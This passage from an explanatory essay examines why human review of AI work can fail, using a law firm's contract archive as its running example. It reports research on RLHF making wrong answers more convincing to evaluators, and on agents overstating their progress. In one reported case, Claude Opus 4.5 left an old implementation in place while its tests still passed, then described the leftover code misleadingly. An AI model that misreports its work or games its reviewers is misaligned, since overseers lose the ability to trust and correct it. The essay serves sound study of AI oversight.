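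All of these studies needed correct answers to the hard questions to measure whether training helped, so they are evidence about questions that are harder but still checkable. An improvement on hard questions also doesn't show how often the model still gets them wrong. Training might reduce the model's errors on penalty clauses from 30% to 20%, but the firm would need marked answers about penalty clauses to know either figure.

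### Summarizing a book in steps

Another approach divides a task that is too large to check into smaller ones. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained models to summarize whole books this way. A model summarized short sections of a book, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. A person could judge each step by comparing the new summary with the text it was based on, without reading the book.

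For the archive, the firm could have the model summarize each of 100 contracts, reducing it from 4,000 tokens to 400. The model could then combine the summaries in groups of ten, reduce each group to 400 tokens, and combine the ten results into one. That makes 111 steps, none with an input longer than 4,000 tokens. A lawyer could check any one step in about 15 minutes.

Mistakes can still pass upward. If the first summary of the Leeds lease gives the wrong end date, the next summary may repeat it. A lawyer who checks only the second step will approve it, because the input contains the same wrong date. To find the mistake, somebody has to check the first step, and a random check of ten steps has only a 9% chance of including that one. Facts can also disappear. An important fact with a 98% chance of surviving each step has a 94% chance of surviving all three.

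A link between distant contracts can be lost even if every step is reasonable. The model may leave the amendment to the Leeds lease out of its summary because it seems minor and nothing in that step's input shows that the firm is about to make plans based on the original end date. A lawyer could approve all 111 steps and the final summary would still be wrong. Checking each step measures how well the model summarizes what it was given, not necessarily how well the final summary describes the archive.

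### Mistakes that survive training

All the methods above rely on human judgment at some point. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training a model on that judgment can make its remaining mistakes harder to find. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, concerns plans to have AI systems do alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as its developers intend. It argues that the problem can arise even if the systems don't sabotage the work. If reviewers consistently miss a certain kind of mistake, training on their approval doesn't discourage the model from making it.

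Suppose a model makes 50 obvious mistakes and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones. The table shows two possible results of training on their reviews. In one, every mistake they caught disappears, and in the other, the model replaces each caught mistake with a subtle one.

| Stage | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Mistakes reviewers find | Recall |
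|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After training, caught mistakes disappear | 5 | 45 | 9 | 18% |
| After training, caught mistakes become subtle | 5 | 95 | 14 | 14% |

In the first case, the number of reported mistakes falls by 82%, but the true number falls by only 50%. In the second, the reported number falls by 72% and the true number doesn't fall at all. Planted errors wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. If half of them were obvious and half subtle, like the model's old mistakes, measured recall would still be 50%. The firm would then estimate that 18 mistakes remained in the first case and 28 in the second, when the true numbers were 50 and 100.

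*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides some experimental evidence for this effect. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to QuALITY questions and programming problems. RLHF didn't make the models better at either task, but it made their answers more convincing. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on programming. The effect might be smaller for evaluators with more time, such as lawyers with a whole afternoon.

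The firm could create a weaker version of the same problem even without training the model. If it tries 20 sets of instructions and keeps the one with the fewest reported mistakes, it may choose the one whose mistakes its lawyers are worst at finding.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect models to make some mistakes that people wouldn't, which reviewers may not think to look for. Training on a checkable substitute doesn't solve this. For example, a developer could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would learn to design better ones. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the model could become very good at predicting their results without learning what makes a good test. The developer couldn't tell whether this had happened without another way to judge the tests the model designs.

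### Ten pieces of evidence with one flaw

People can combine evidence badly even if each piece is sound by its own standards. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that all suggest a new model is safe. If all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide much less assurance than ten independent findings would.

The firm could make the same mistake with its review of penalty clauses. Suppose the firm starts with even odds that the review is seriously flawed, then runs ten checks on it. A sound review passes every check, while a flawed one has a 20% chance of passing each. If the checks are independent and the review passes all ten, the chance that it is flawed falls to about one in ten million.

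Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten checks share a mistaken assumption about the law that makes them pass any review. After ten passes, the chance that the review is flawed is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. A hundred more checks of the same kind would hardly change that. The assumption may come from the model or from the lawyers, who could have learned the same outdated rule. Splitting the work into smaller questions doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide how far the answers depend on one another.

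### Reasons for more confidence

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) predates Bowkis and colleagues' argument but partly answers it. Much alignment research is experimental and resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Carlsmith expects more difficulty with conceptual research, where people can rely on little except their own thinking, but argues that automating the experimental work could help a great deal with the rest.

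Bowkis and colleagues respond to this argument by pointing out that science has often corrected its mistakes through repeated testing, but in alignment a developer might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after releasing a dangerous system. Mistakes about contracts are easier to recover from. If the model gets the Leeds lease wrong, the landlord will eventually write to the firm, which can correct the entry and look for similar mistakes. But a misjudged penalty clause might not be discovered until there is a dispute, and most clauses never reach a court.

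Training can also reward work that is easier to check. *FindTheFlaws* describes a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which one model learned to write solutions to school maths problems that a weaker model could verify. Some of the training used deliberately misleading solutions, so that the weaker model would learn to spot them. The solutions became easier to check, but accuracy fell modestly. In an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues, criticisms written by a model helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. Both results are some evidence that training does not have to hide mistakes, but they come from tasks with fairly clear answers.

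Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing up a task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They suggest testing this on tasks that only experts can judge, as in sandwiching, and on finished research projects whose results the model hasn't seen.

### Overstated work on large tasks

The 2026 Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI agents often leave work unfinished, play down problems and claim success. They do this mostly on tasks that are larger, more difficult or hard to check with a program. They tend to skip the harder parts, where failure isn't immediately obvious.

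In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the model described the leftover functions as a way to keep the program compatible. When the researcher asked directly whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

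A second AI reviewer helped but was sometimes misled by the first one's description of its work. On some hard tasks, runs that cheated looked better to reviewers than runs that had accomplished more. For the same reason, the firm shouldn't judge a review of the archive by how thorough the model's covering note sounds.

Length seemed to matter too. Opus 4.5 often stopped early as it neared the end of its 200,000-token context window. Opus 4.6, with a million-token window, tended to stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. These counts include the agent's own work as well as its input, so they don't show that an agent given a 400,000-token archive wouldn't stop early.

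The essay is a detailed account of one person's experience, mostly with two Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced, along with reports from colleagues. It is good evidence that these failures occur and can go unnoticed for a while, but it can't establish how common they are. Redwood Research acknowledges that the researcher's work was unusually difficult and that the agents ran for long periods without supervision, which probably made such behaviour more frequent. Large tasks are also often hard to check, so the observations can't separate the effects of size, difficulty and checkability. The researcher gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts often disagree.

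The firm could check whether the model overstates its work by having it review the 100 marked contracts as one input and list every clause it skipped or was unsure about. The lawyers already know the right answers, so they could count the model's mistakes that were missing from that list.
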